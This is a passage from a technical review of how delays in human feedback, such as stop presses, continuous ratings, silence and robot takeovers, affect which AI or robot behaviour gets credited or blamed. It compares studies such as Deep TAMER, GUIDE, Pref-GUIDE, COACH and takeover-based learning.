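That comes to about 9 seconds for token 45 and 56 seconds for token 300. No fixed delay distribution fits both.

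The reading speed in this example is plausible but somewhat low. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) predicts an average of 233 milliseconds per word for text written by language models, which is about 5.7 tokens a second at three words to every four tokens. Xiao and Yang had people adjust a stream until it matched their own reading speed. Across ten passages, 6 words (8 tokens) a second was fast enough for 65 percent of readers. At that speed, a reader would have read 80 tokens after 10 seconds and still be 520 behind.

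Differences in reading speed between readers matter more as time passes. If a system assumes 5 tokens a second and the reader reads 6, the estimate is off by 10 tokens after 10 seconds and by 60 after a minute. The difficulty of the text also changes the pace. Xiao and Yang's participants preferred a slower stream for a passage on economics than for a bedtime story.

People also don't always read from top to bottom. Someone may skip to the conclusion, reread a confusing sentence, or see at a glance that the answer is in the wrong language or far too long. In the last case, the rating applies to the whole answer, so matching it to any one position in the text would be wrong. Scrolling gives some evidence of where a person is reading, and eye tracking would give more.

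With slower streaming, a press would come closer to the text the reader is reacting to. Xiao and Yang propose adjusting the speed to the difficulty of the passage to save computing power. They calculate that about 12 words a second would satisfy 99 percent of readers of the economics passage. At that speed, the example reader would be about 110 tokens behind after 10 seconds instead of 550. The slower pace needn't harm understanding. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) reports that an early experiment found better comprehension at 30 characters a second than at 960.

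Another solution is to ask for ratings at fixed points. For *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), people read stories one segment at a time and rated the suspense or humor after each. Because each of the 6,190 ratings has a known place in the text, there is no need to guess how far the person had read, though they may still have been reacting to an earlier segment.

How an answer is displayed can affect how people rate it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When someone entered a prompt that a model had answered before, the site randomly either streamed a new answer or displayed a stored one all at once. The same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when streamed and 29 percent when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.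 A reward model trained on these votes would attribute the effect of the display to the wording.

### Interruptions and stop presses

Unlike readers of text, listeners have to follow a voice assistant at the pace it speaks, but its software often generates words well before playing them. In *What Did I Just Say?*, Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026) asked voice systems to count from 1 to 30, interrupted them, and asked which number they had just reached. Some reported numbers far beyond the last one they had spoken aloud. If an engineer matches an interruption to the newest generated text, they may attribute the listener's objection to words the listener never heard.

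Zhou and colleagues trained a model that receives its own played audio as an input. In their interruption test, the share of replies consistent with what the user had heard rose from 7.8 to 73.0 percent. The equivalent fix for feedback is to log the playback position at each interruption, which makes the listener's reaction time the main uncertainty again.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have timed people's stop presses or live ratings during streamed text or speech and checked which words they were reacting to. Research on interruptions has mostly examined how systems respond to them. The benchmark used by *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) measures "stop latency" from the user's interruption to the moment the system falls silent. This leaves out the delay that matters for attribution, which is the time between the words that prompted the interruption and the interruption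 itself.

Several of these studies also have no data on human timing. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a language model playing the user decides when to interrupt. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) simulates patients' interruptions by cutting off written transcripts, and in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) the researchers inserted the interruptions themselves. The one-second reaction time in the streaming example is therefore an assumption. If it were three seconds, as for emotion ratings, the target would move from token 45 to token 35. That change is small compared with the 550 tokens between the reader and the end of the text.

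## Studies of people training agents in real time

The people who trained Deep TAMER to play the Atari game Bowling typically gave their ratings two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues report that trainers tended to wait until they could see how many pins had fallen, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean they were slow to react. A credit window based on reaction times would miss the throw, even if those times were accurate.

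### Two delay distributions in a bowling game

In Bowling, the player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. The agent chose an action about 20 times a second. Each trainer practiced for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15.

Nine trainers used a uniform delay distribution from 0.28 to 4.0 seconds, and eight used the gamma distribution that Knox and Stone suggested (shape 2.0, scale 0.28). Warnell and colleagues plot the average game score against training time, and the uniform distribution has the better curve.

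The credit formula may explain this. The uniform distribution gives 54 percent of the credit to behavior two to four seconds before the press, but the gamma gives it only about 0.6 percent, or 1.2 percent if shifted by 0.2 seconds to allow for a minimum reaction time. Either way, the gamma gives nearly all the credit to the last two seconds, when the ball was usually on its way or had already hit the pins.

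The comparison is small, and different people used the two distributions. The uniform distribution is also later and wider than the gamma, so we can't tell from the result which difference helped. A third group with a window from two to four seconds could have separated the two effects.

A wide window may also do less harm in Bowling than in most tasks. At 20 actions a second, the uniform window covers about 74 time steps, and only a few of them affect where the ball goes. Once the ball has curved, the agent's choices can't affect the throw, so errors in what the method learns about them hardly matter. For an agent steering through traffic, the same window could spread the penalty for one mistake over dozens of useful actions.

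Deep TAMER also stores each rating with every step in its window and trains on these pairs repeatedly. This makes better use of scarce ratings but repeats any attribution error.

### One constant delay for 50 people

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used a constant delay instead of a time window to match ratings to behavior. Fifty people with no prior experience of the tasks watched an agent play and rated it continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. The training method shifted each rating back in time by the delay and added it to the game's own reward.

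Zhang and colleagues used a delay of two seconds in a modified version of Bowling and one second in two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. They chose these values after trying the system themselves and judging which delay best matched their ratings to the actions they had meant to rate. They consider a constant delay reasonable for continuous ratings and note that earlier studies disagreed about the right window.

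The emotion ratings that Mariooryad and Busso studied were also continuous, yet a single evaluator's lag varied widely from one event to the next. The designers' delay may also be too short for newcomers, who don't know the games as well. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused the same ratings and counted ten consecutive ratings as five seconds. At that rate, if a participant took three seconds to respond in a maze game, the one-second shift would place the rating four steps too late.

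Even with the fixed shift, ten minutes of human feedback raised the success rate by up to 30 percent over the same learning algorithm without feedback. In the maze games, GUIDE also did much better than an updated Deep TAMER that used a uniform window from 0.2 to 1 second. But this comparison doesn't show that a shift works better than a window, because GUIDE learned from the game's rewards as well as the ratings, while Deep TAMER learned only from ratings.

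Before training an agent, each participant took six cognitive tests. In the reflex test, they clicked as soon as the screen changed from yellow to green. Participants with faster reflexes tended to train better Hide-and-Seek agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in such a fast game, people who respond more quickly match their ratings more closely to the actions they are judging.

That is plausible, but reflexes alone would probably change the timing only slightly. If two people's reflexes differ by 0.1 seconds and ratings are half a second apart, the difference moves a rating to another step only about one time in five. People with fast reflexes may also be more attentive or more used to video games. Six tests and three games give 18 possible links, some of which could appear by chance. The best predictors of overall success were two tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes, both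 scored on accuracy. A better check would be to estimate each participant's delay, correct for it, and see whether the link with reflexes disappears.

### Comparing ratings within five seconds

Ji and Chen found that GUIDE's participants often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behavior at different times. They attribute this to shifting standards. For example, a trainer may praise an agent for exploring at first but later expect it to head straight for the treasure. Delayed ratings could produce a similar pattern, because two identical maneuvers would receive different ratings if the agent was doing different things just before them.

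Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE, compares only ratings from the same five seconds, when the trainer's standard has had little time to change. Ten ratings give 45 pairs. The behavior with the higher rating counts as preferred, but ratings that differ by less than 5 percent of the scale count as a tie. A reward model learns from these comparisons. Agents did worse when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, as one would expect if standards drift. They didn't test whether delay contributed to the inconsistency.

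Comparing nearby ratings corrects for a change in the evaluator's standards but not for a lag. Suppose the agent behaves badly in steps 5 and 6 of a ten-step window and well in the others. If the ratings are still one second late after the fixed shift, the low ratings fall on steps 7 and 8. With correct timing, a good step would beat a bad one in 16 comparisons. With the lag, 12 of those become ties and the other 4 are reversed, so steps 5 and 6 beat steps 7 and 8. The method also learns 12 false preferences for the other six good steps over steps 7 and 8.

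With ratings from the 15 participants who scored highest on the cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games. With ratings from all 50 participants, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. A version that combined different participants' reward models by voting on each comparison did best overall, and in the maze games it beat a reward hand-designed by experts. Although voting can cancel out one person's lapses of attention, it can't remove a delay in feedback that all participants share.

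### Three window lengths

Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, compared credit windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal by following the right-hand wall and then the bottom wall. It learned from 10 good demonstrations and 50 flawed ones. A person watched replays of the flawed demonstrations and pressed keys to mark good and bad behavior. The method applied each press to the states in the credit window before it.

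| Credit window | Success rate | Share of steps that broke a safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 68.8% | 12.4% |
| 600 ms | 70.8% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 75.8% | 11.9% |

The longest window had the highest success rate and the middle one the fewest violations. Poole and Lee give the spread of the success rates as 46, 45 and 43 percentage points, but these figures don't allow a ranking of the windows. They follow from the success rates alone and don't measure how much the results varied between training runs. Each test episode either succeeds or fails, so if a share *p* of episodes succeeds, their standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For the three success rates, this gives 0.46, 0.45 and 0.43, which match the spreads in the paper.

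Each success rate comes from 2,500 test episodes but only five training runs, and episodes from the same run aren't independent evidence about the window's effect. If success rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two windows would have a standard error of about 6.3 points. The gap between the shortest and longest windows is 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

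Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. A longer window applies each press to more states, including earlier ones, so the advantage of 1,000 milliseconds, if real, might come from the agent receiving more feedback or from the feedback covering earlier behavior.

### Better learning from misplaced ratings

An agent can learn well even if its credit window never contains the moment the trainer is reacting to, because the agent often keeps doing the same thing for a while. Suppose a trainer responds after 1.5 seconds but the method assumes 0.5, so it credits each rating to a moment one second too late. If the agent changes its action at random, once every ten seconds on average, it will still be doing the same thing one second later about 90 percent of the time (e⁻⁰·¹), so the method will usually credit the right action. If the agent changes its action once a second on average,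 the share falls to 37 percent.

A wide window can also work without identifying which action the trainer is reacting to. When a trainer rates many throws, good aiming positions collect more praise than bad ones, even if each rating also covers dozens of irrelevant steps. All nine of Deep TAMER's trainers produced agents that played at least as well as the trainers themselves, so the ratings contained enough information to learn the game. But the method may never have identified which action a particular rating was about.

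Learning methods usually differ in more than the delay they assume. In the robot tests in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, one of the researchers trained COACH in five behaviors, while TAMER, with a feedback window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, learned only three. The paper attributes TAMER's failures to how it interprets the size of a rating and to its inability to reinforce a long sequence of actions. COACH's success is therefore weak evidence for its assumed delay of 0.198 seconds.

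Researchers can check whether a time window contains the behavior a trainer was reacting to only if they know which behavior that was. They know this for simulated trainers, but they have to ask real ones. An experimenter could pause the agent after some of the trainer's presses and have the trainer mark the behavior they meant. The experimenter could then apply windows of equal width, at different distances from the press, to the same recorded ratings and see which window contains the marked behavior most often. That window may not be the one that produces the best agent.

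### Reward in anticipation

All these methods assume that a rating refers to something the agent has already done. But Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people also give rewards in anticipation of good actions, according to *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015).

Suppose the delivery robot reaches the junction at 10.0 seconds, and the evaluator presses "good" at 9.7 to encourage it to go left. With a window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the press, TAMER assigns the praise to the robot's approach between 8.9 and 9.5 seconds. If the robot then turns right, TAMER has reinforced the behavior that led to the mistake the evaluator was trying to prevent. A longer window doesn't help, because it only adds earlier behavior.

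A method that allowed negative latency could credit an action that came after the feedback, but only if the encouraged action followed. If the evaluator encourages a left turn and the robot turns right, there is no correct action to credit. Thomaz and Breazeal instead used feedback as guidance on what the agent should try next. In their experiments, this improved the agent's exploration without changing the task's reward.

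A negative rating can also partly reflect what the evaluator expects the agent to do next. Poole and Lee describe an evaluator who pressed "bad" when the agent left the desired path or appeared to be leaving it. Similarly, a supervisor may take over a robot to prevent a collision. A method that assigns feedback only to past behavior would have to treat the early signs of a mistake as the mistake itself, which makes sense only if those signs usually lead to it.

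### Ratings relative to earlier behavior

People may rate the same action differently depending on what the agent did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The dog moved one step at a time, and the workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50 before the next, so there was little doubt about which step a rating referred to.

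The researchers had programmed the dog's behavior in advance. In the first two rounds, one group saw it walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take a detour, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third round, every group saw the detour. The ratings of its first step were:

| Behavior in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
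| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

The group that had seen the worst behavior tended to praise the step, while the other groups tended to punish it. The difference between the first group and each of the others was statistically significant. All the groups saw the dog do the same thing in the same place, so "good" seems to have meant something like "better than before".

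COACH models feedback as the advantage of an action over the agent's usual behavior. If the best route is worth 10 points, the detour 5 and the green route 0, the detour has an advantage of +5 for a dog that usually walks through the green squares and −5 for one that usually takes the best route. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage is 0, but people who rated that dog gave an average of −18.3. The advantage explains why the sign of the ratings changed but doesn't fit all of them, probably because people also compared the dog with the behavior they wanted.

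Timing errors are harder to identify because a trainer's standards can rise during a session. If a log shows praise for a detour in the first minute and blame for the same detour in the tenth, both ratings may be matched to the right action, with the trainer expecting more by the tenth minute. In that case, an engineer who widened the credit window to reconcile the ratings would be correcting a timing error that hadn't occurred.

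### Silence as feedback

A trainer can also communicate by giving no feedback. Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats that appeared every two seconds from different directions. In two studies with volunteers, some recruited from dog-training groups, trainers rewarded most correct actions and gave no feedback on most wrong ones in 125 of 227 sessions. In another 93 sessions, they usually responded to both.

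Online workers used the reward-focused strategy much less. Across three studies with differently drawn agents, workers in 86 percent of the sessions that Loftin and colleagues analyzed usually responded to both correct and wrong actions. A lack of feedback therefore means different things depending on the trainer.

Their model uses μ⁺ for the probability that the trainer stays silent after judging an action correct, μ⁻ for the same probability after judging it wrong, and ε for the chance of misjudging it. Then

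P(silence after a correct action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

With ε = 0.05, typical strategies give these probabilities:

| Trainer's strategy | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% |
| Mostly punishments | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

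If a trainer mostly gives rewards, silence is about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one, but if the trainer uses both rewards and punishments, silence doesn't indicate whether the action was correct. One of Loftin and colleagues' algorithms infers the trainer's strategy during training. In their second volunteer study, it learned the complete behavior in fewer steps than a version that assumed the trainer used rewards and punishments equally.

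Timing errors can mislead such an algorithm. If a reward for one action arrives after the next rat has appeared, the algorithm registers no feedback for the first action and a reward for the second. If the trainer mostly gives rewards, the algorithm would then wrongly lower its estimate of the first action and might wrongly raise its estimate of the second. One participant reported that "my timing was off on the reward and punishment", but the model doesn't account for such errors. It also treats a trainer who looked away like one who deliberately withheld a reward.

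Silence is harder to interpret in longer tasks. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues had 30 online workers train a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving a chair to another room. In just over 80 percent of training sessions, the workers responded to fewer than half of the correct actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones. Because the dog often behaved correctly without help, many of the silences may have meant that it should carry on.

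### Slowing the agent

Peng and colleagues also varied the size of the dog's steps and the time between them:

| Dog's movement | Share of tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Small, fast steps | 77.8% |
| Large, fast steps | 91.1% |
| Small, slow steps | 91.1% |
| Large, slow steps | 93.3% |

Small, fast steps gave the worst result, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The suggested explanation is that the algorithm could apply feedback to the wrong action. If a worker pressed "punish" twice for one action, the dog might plan a different action after the first press and receive the second before carrying it out. The algorithm could then count the second punishment against the new plan, and the dog would continue the action the worker had objected to.

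As in the example of actions A and B, a slower agent leaves more time for a rating to arrive before the next action. But workers did 37 percent less training when the dog moved slowly, possibly because they got tired of waiting.

Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, tried to reduce this cost by slowing the dog only when it was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of its choice,

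*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*)

where *p*(*a*) is the estimated probability that action *a* is the best one. *H* is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all actions seem equally good. One of the three rules they developed uses the slow speed whenever *H* is above 0.1. With two possible actions, that means the dog moves slowly unless it is about 98 percent sure which is better.

In a study with 60 participants, a virtual dog that varied its speed did better on several measures than dogs with a fixed speed, and trainers gave more explicit feedback where the dog was uncertain. Peng and colleagues varied the speed to encourage such feedback and give people time to think, so the benefit may have come from more ratings rather than better timing. Researchers could separate the two by comparing how often ratings are applied to the intended action at each speed.

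Varying the speed with the robot's confidence also doesn't help when the robot is confident but wrong. If the delivery robot is confident that it should turn right, it will take the wrong turn at full speed, and the evaluator's "bad" will be as likely as before to arrive while the robot is recovering from the mistake. Slowing down at every junction, regardless of the robot's confidence, would give the evaluator time to respond.

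## Records of people taking control from robots

Slowing the delivery robot at junctions gives a supervisor more time to respond, but a supervisor who can take control may still choose to wait. Suppose the robot turns right into the wrong corridor at 10.0 seconds and the supervisor takes over at 13.0 seconds. The log doesn't record whether the supervisor reacted late, waited for the robot to turn back, or took over because the robot was heading for a parked trolley.

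### Labeling the moments before a takeover

Zhu and colleagues build on Spencer and colleagues' method, which rewards states in which nobody steps in and treats states shortly before a takeover as bad. The system uses these labels to learn a *cost function*, which estimates how bad an action is in a given state. The robot then learns to imitate the human's driving and avoid behavior with a high cost.

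The rule works if people take over promptly. At five steps a second, a window of 5 steps before the takeover runs from 12.0 to 13.0 seconds. This window misses the wrong turn, so the rule labels the turn as good. A window of 30 steps starts at 7.0 seconds and includes the turn, but the rule then also labels three seconds of correct driving before the junction as bad.

Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps on delayed takeovers. Neither worked well when every state had to be labeled good or bad, so for their main comparison they labeled only the states outside the 30-step window as good.

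In *ValueFormer* (2026), Sa, Stulov and Bhageria trained a detector to spot mistakes by a two-armed robot that assembles sandwiches. They labeled behavior as bad from 1.5 seconds before a takeover until 3 seconds after it began. They left a similar gap in the training data from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover, when the fault may or may not have started.

The data came from 134 runs with 333 takeovers, and the researchers set aside 24 runs for testing. They compared a detector trained only on mistakes people had marked by hand with one that also learned from takeovers. With both set to raise a false alarm on 5 percent of video frames, the first detector flagged 35 percent of mistakes before the operator reacted, and the second flagged 95 percent. The takeover labels also increased the median warning time from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds.

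Sa and colleagues point out that the test is partly circular. The correct answers also came from takeovers, so a high score shows that the detector agrees with operators about where to intervene, not that it recognizes failure independently. They exempt the warning time from this criticism because they measured it against the recorded start of each takeover.

Even so, the warning time doesn't show when the fault began. Sa and colleagues report that the detector's predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, roughly half of its eight-second history. If that holds for a typical takeover, the fault began about 4 seconds before the warning and 6.4 seconds before the takeover, so the start of the fault would be labeled good.

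### Accumulated error and reports in hindsight

A fixed window can't fit a supervisor who responds quickly to some faults and slowly to others. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a person takes over when the total error in a recent stretch exceeds their tolerance:

takeover at step *t* if Σ *c*\*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) > α, summed from *i* = *t* − *w* to *t*

Here *c*\* is the supervisor's own view of how bad each action is, *w* is the length of the stretch they consider, and α is their tolerance, which is low for an attentive supervisor and high for a distracted or trusting one.

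Suppose the robot drifts towards a wall and each step adds an error of 0.3. A supervisor with α = 1 takes over on the fourth step, after 0.8 seconds. One with α = 4 takes over on the fourteenth, after 2.8 seconds. A single error of 5 makes both take over immediately. If the drift adds 0.1 per step and *w* is 30, the total never exceeds 3.1, so the supervisor with α = 4 never takes over. The model resembles leaky evidence accumulation, except that each old error drops out abruptly instead of fading. It also represents a distracted supervisor as a tolerant one, although someone looking at a phone isn't adding up errors.

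The system can't observe α, so it asks. Supervisors choose one of four levels, which is easier than estimating a delay in seconds, and they can do so after all the data have been collected:

1. The agent made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown.
2. It made a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps.
3. It was in a critical state, and the run would have ended without immediate action.
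4. It had already crashed, or the supervisor was too late to save the run.

These levels describe how serious the situation had become, not how long the supervisor took to respond. Someone who responds instantly to a sudden swerve might still report level 3. The method needs severity because it uses the levels to compare stretches of driving. If a supervisor took over at level 3, the stretch before the takeover must have had a severity above 3. If a supervisor with a tolerance of 3 or less didn't interrupt a stretch, its severity must have been no more than 3, so it was better. The method doesn't make this comparison with a stretch left uninterrupted by a supervisor with a tolerance of 4, who might have let something worse pass.

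If *C*ᵢ and *C*ⱼ are the total costs that the system estimates for two stretches, the probability that stretch *i* is the worse one is

e^*C*ᵢ / (e^*C*ᵢ + e^*C*ⱼ)

Training adjusts the cost function until these probabilities fit the comparisons. As in the original version of TAMER, the fit depends only on the totals, so the data can show that an action, such as the approach to the junction, was not at fault if it also appears in good stretches.

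Comparisons alone constrain the costs too loosely, so the researchers also add random noise to the expert's actions and train the cost function to predict how much noise was added.

### Results with human and simulated experts

Human experts supervised three simulated driving tasks: a busy highway, a roundabout and a left turn across traffic. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many experts took part. A fourth task, controlling a simulated humanoid body, is too hard for people, so a trained program acted as the expert and measured error as the squared difference between its own action and the robot's.

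The table compares the new method with Spencer and colleagues' rule and with HG-DAgger, which trains the robot to copy what people do during takeovers. A run counts as failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | Expert | Measure | HG-DAgger | Spencer's rule | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Human | Distance | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Highway | Human | Failed runs | 85% | 100% | 34% |
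| Roundabout | Human | Completed runs | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout | Human | Failed runs | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Left turn | Human | Completed runs | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Left turn | Human | Failed runs | 45% | 44% | 40% |
| Humanoid | Simulated | Reward | 3,344 | 2,433 | 3,863 |

The improvement is large on the highway, where the experts took over more than 2,200 times, but small for the left turn. The driver trained with Spencer's rule was the fastest on the highway but failed every time. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the rule counting too many states as acceptable when people had been slow to interrupt.

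During data collection, the researchers gave the experts a target level of tolerance and raised it as the robot improved. In further highway tests, they used these targets as labels instead of the experts' own hindsight reports. Distance fell from 928 to 706 and failures rose from 34 to 58 percent, though the method still beat its rivals. Removing the extra unsupervised runs, in which the system automatically labeled every crash as level 4, raised failures to 50 percent of test drives.

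In the second half of the evaluation, Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of delay by training HG-DAgger on three humanoid data sets of equal size. The reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. HG-DAgger doesn't label the moments before a takeover, so blame assigned to the wrong moments can't explain the difference. When takeovers come late, the robot mostly sees how to get out of serious trouble and sees few examples of how to avoid it. The expert was simulated, so the researchers could control its delays more precisely than a person's.

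### Waiting for the robot to recover

While collecting the driving data, Zhu and colleagues saw that experts sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover. A study of tunnel exploration, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), gives better evidence of deliberate waiting because everyone saw the same failures. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot on four missions. Participants could intervene once per mission by giving the robot a new waypoint.

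The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to solve problems itself. One intermediate operator reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. At five steps a second, that is 50 to 100 steps, far more than reaction time can explain.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated what happened after each intervention. On average, the robot explored no more of the tunnels after novices intervened than it did alone, and on one mission it did better without human help. Some interventions therefore interrupted behavior that would have turned out well, and a rule that counts whatever precedes an intervention as bad would teach the robot to avoid that behavior.

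How long people wait also depends on what they expect of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put colored blocks into matching holes. Participants could push the arm whenever they thought it needed correcting. The robot's planned movement would have succeeded in 75 percent of trials for half of the participants and in 25 percent for the other half.

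Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later, but they found the opposite. When the arm moved directly to its goal, people corrected the competent robot after 13.5 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.3. People also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8 percent of the competent robot's successful movements, compared with 2.0 percent of the incompetent robot's. They failed to correct 11.3 percent of the incompetent robot's failures, compared with 2.8 percent of the competent robot's. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

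Zhu and colleagues assumed the reverse when they raised the target tolerance as their robot improved. Both may be right in different circumstances. In the block experiment, each person saw a robot whose skill was fixed, and each movement was short. An operator who has watched a robot recover many times may wait longer, as the experienced tunnel operators did. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same supervisors while one robot improves.

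### Stalled progress and the preceding path

A lack of progress can also prompt a takeover. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 runs with about 200,000 time steps. They also trained a strong reference policy for each task to estimate how promising each state was, *V*(*s*). They could then check whether people had reacted to a bad action or to a lack of progress over the last *k* steps, measured as *V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋ₖ).

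The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not a person took over, but its progress was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. On held-out test data, a rule based on progress identified 61 percent of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on the latest action. However, only 17.5 percent of the cases flagged by the progress rule were actual interventions, compared with 11 percent for the other rule, so people evidently did not intervene in many stalls. The participants' job was to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain the result if their instructions were worded that way.

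If a person takes over because the robot has stalled, the last action before the takeover is no more responsible for the stall than the actions before it. In a separate test, four people supervised robots that used six learning methods. One method, which penalizes behavior just before a takeover, failed to learn within the time allowed.

Rewarding the human's correction can cause the opposite error. Reinforcement learning normally passes credit back to earlier states, so a bonus for the correction also makes the fault that led to it look valuable. If credit shrinks by 1 percent per step, an action 15 steps before the takeover receives 86 percent of the bonus. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by training two value estimates. The first includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices, but it takes its estimate of future rewards from the second, which is trained without the bonus. When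 they used a single estimate in a small navigation task, the bonus spread across the whole map and the agent got stuck.

The corrections were also poor examples. The researchers estimated that an average action during a takeover led to a path to the goal 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for planned demonstrations. Almost a third of the takeovers moved the robot further from success. A takeover is therefore more reliable as evidence that something was wrong than as evidence of what the robot should have done.

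Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, also argue that people respond to the path so far and not just to the current state. They trained a neural network to predict when a correction will start, using 3,585 corrections by 120 people in the block-placing task. The network predicted better with seven features of the robot's movement, including its direction and efficiency, than with efficiency alone. Both versions received the whole preceding path, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether the history matters.

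Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the network's predictions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about stalled progress, because distance to the goal is different from progress toward it, and the block-placing robot was unlikely to stall since it followed a planned path to a right or wrong hole.

Many people corrected the robot only near the end of its movement. For earlier corrections, Wang and colleagues predicted which hole the person wanted better by combining the timing with the first push than by using either alone. Timing therefore holds some information about what a person wants, even when it doesn't identify a particular fault. After the person let go of the arm, its position already showed the goal and timing added nothing.

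### Three explanations for one takeover

The delivery robot's log, with its takeover at 13.0 seconds, fits at least three explanations:

| Reason for the takeover | What the supervisor objected to | Result of blaming the last second |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reaction: the robot scraped a wall at 12.2 s | The scrape | Blame includes the right event |
| Deliberate waiting: the robot turned right at 10.0 s and never turned back | The turn and the failure to correct it | The turn escapes blame |
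| Anticipation: the robot seemed about to hit a trolley | A collision that hadn't happened | Blame may fall on harmless driving |

Shifting the window earlier by a fixed delay can correct the first case. In the second, a longer window would include the turn, but the supervisor was also judging the robot's failure to recover, so the takeover shouldn't be attributed to the turn alone. If the robot does recover, turning back at 10.8 seconds, a supervisor who deliberately waits never takes over, and Spencer's rule counts the wrong turn as approved.

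For anticipation, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the person's decision as a comparison between their own action and the one they expect from the robot:

P(takeover) = Φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*)] − *c*)

*Q* is the value of an action, *a*ₕ is what the person would do, and E[*Q*(*s*, *a*)] is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot. The constant *c* is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Suppose a household robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. If the person's own action is worth 10, the robot's expected action 7 and the effort 2, the result is 10 − 7 − 2 = 1, and the probability of a takeover is Φ(1), or 84 percent. With a plastic jar, the robot's expected action might be worth 9, which lowers the probability to 16 percent.

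In this model, the person's expectation can be wrong. They may take over when the robot was about to stop and had made no mistake. The method therefore learns both what the person expects and how the robot should act. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulations, it generally did as well as or better than the alternatives. But the simulated people decided when to take over using the formula the method assumes, so those tests can't show whether real people decide this way.

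The hindsight levels don't distinguish the three explanations either. Level 2 could describe a slow response to a serious mistake or an early response to an expected crash. An engineer would learn more by asking the supervisor when they first became concerned and what they expected to happen next.

### Previews of planned motion

If people can see what a robot intends to do, they can object before it acts. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) tested a simple way to show intent, using a robot whose face is a screen with two eyes. The eyes turned towards whatever the robot was attending to, and in one condition they also showed a mirror image of it. Thirty-three people asked the robot to put an object on a plate and said "stop" if they noticed a mistake.

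With the mirror images, people stopped the robot after 4.7 seconds on average when it went for the wrong object, compared with 5.5 seconds without them. When it chose the wrong plate, they stopped it after 14.6 seconds on average with the images and 15.8 without. These gains are small, given that the robot's eyes revealed the wrong plate long before the arm moved towards it. Krüger and colleagues report that most participants seemed to notice the mistake early but waited until the arm's movement confirmed it, and suggest that people couldn't be sure why the robot was looking at something.

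A few people acted on the preview. The earliest stop for a wrong plate came at 4.3 seconds with mirror images and 14.1 seconds without them. At 4.3 seconds, the robot had not yet moved towards the wrong plate, so a rule that penalizes the second before a stop would penalize its handling of the correct object.

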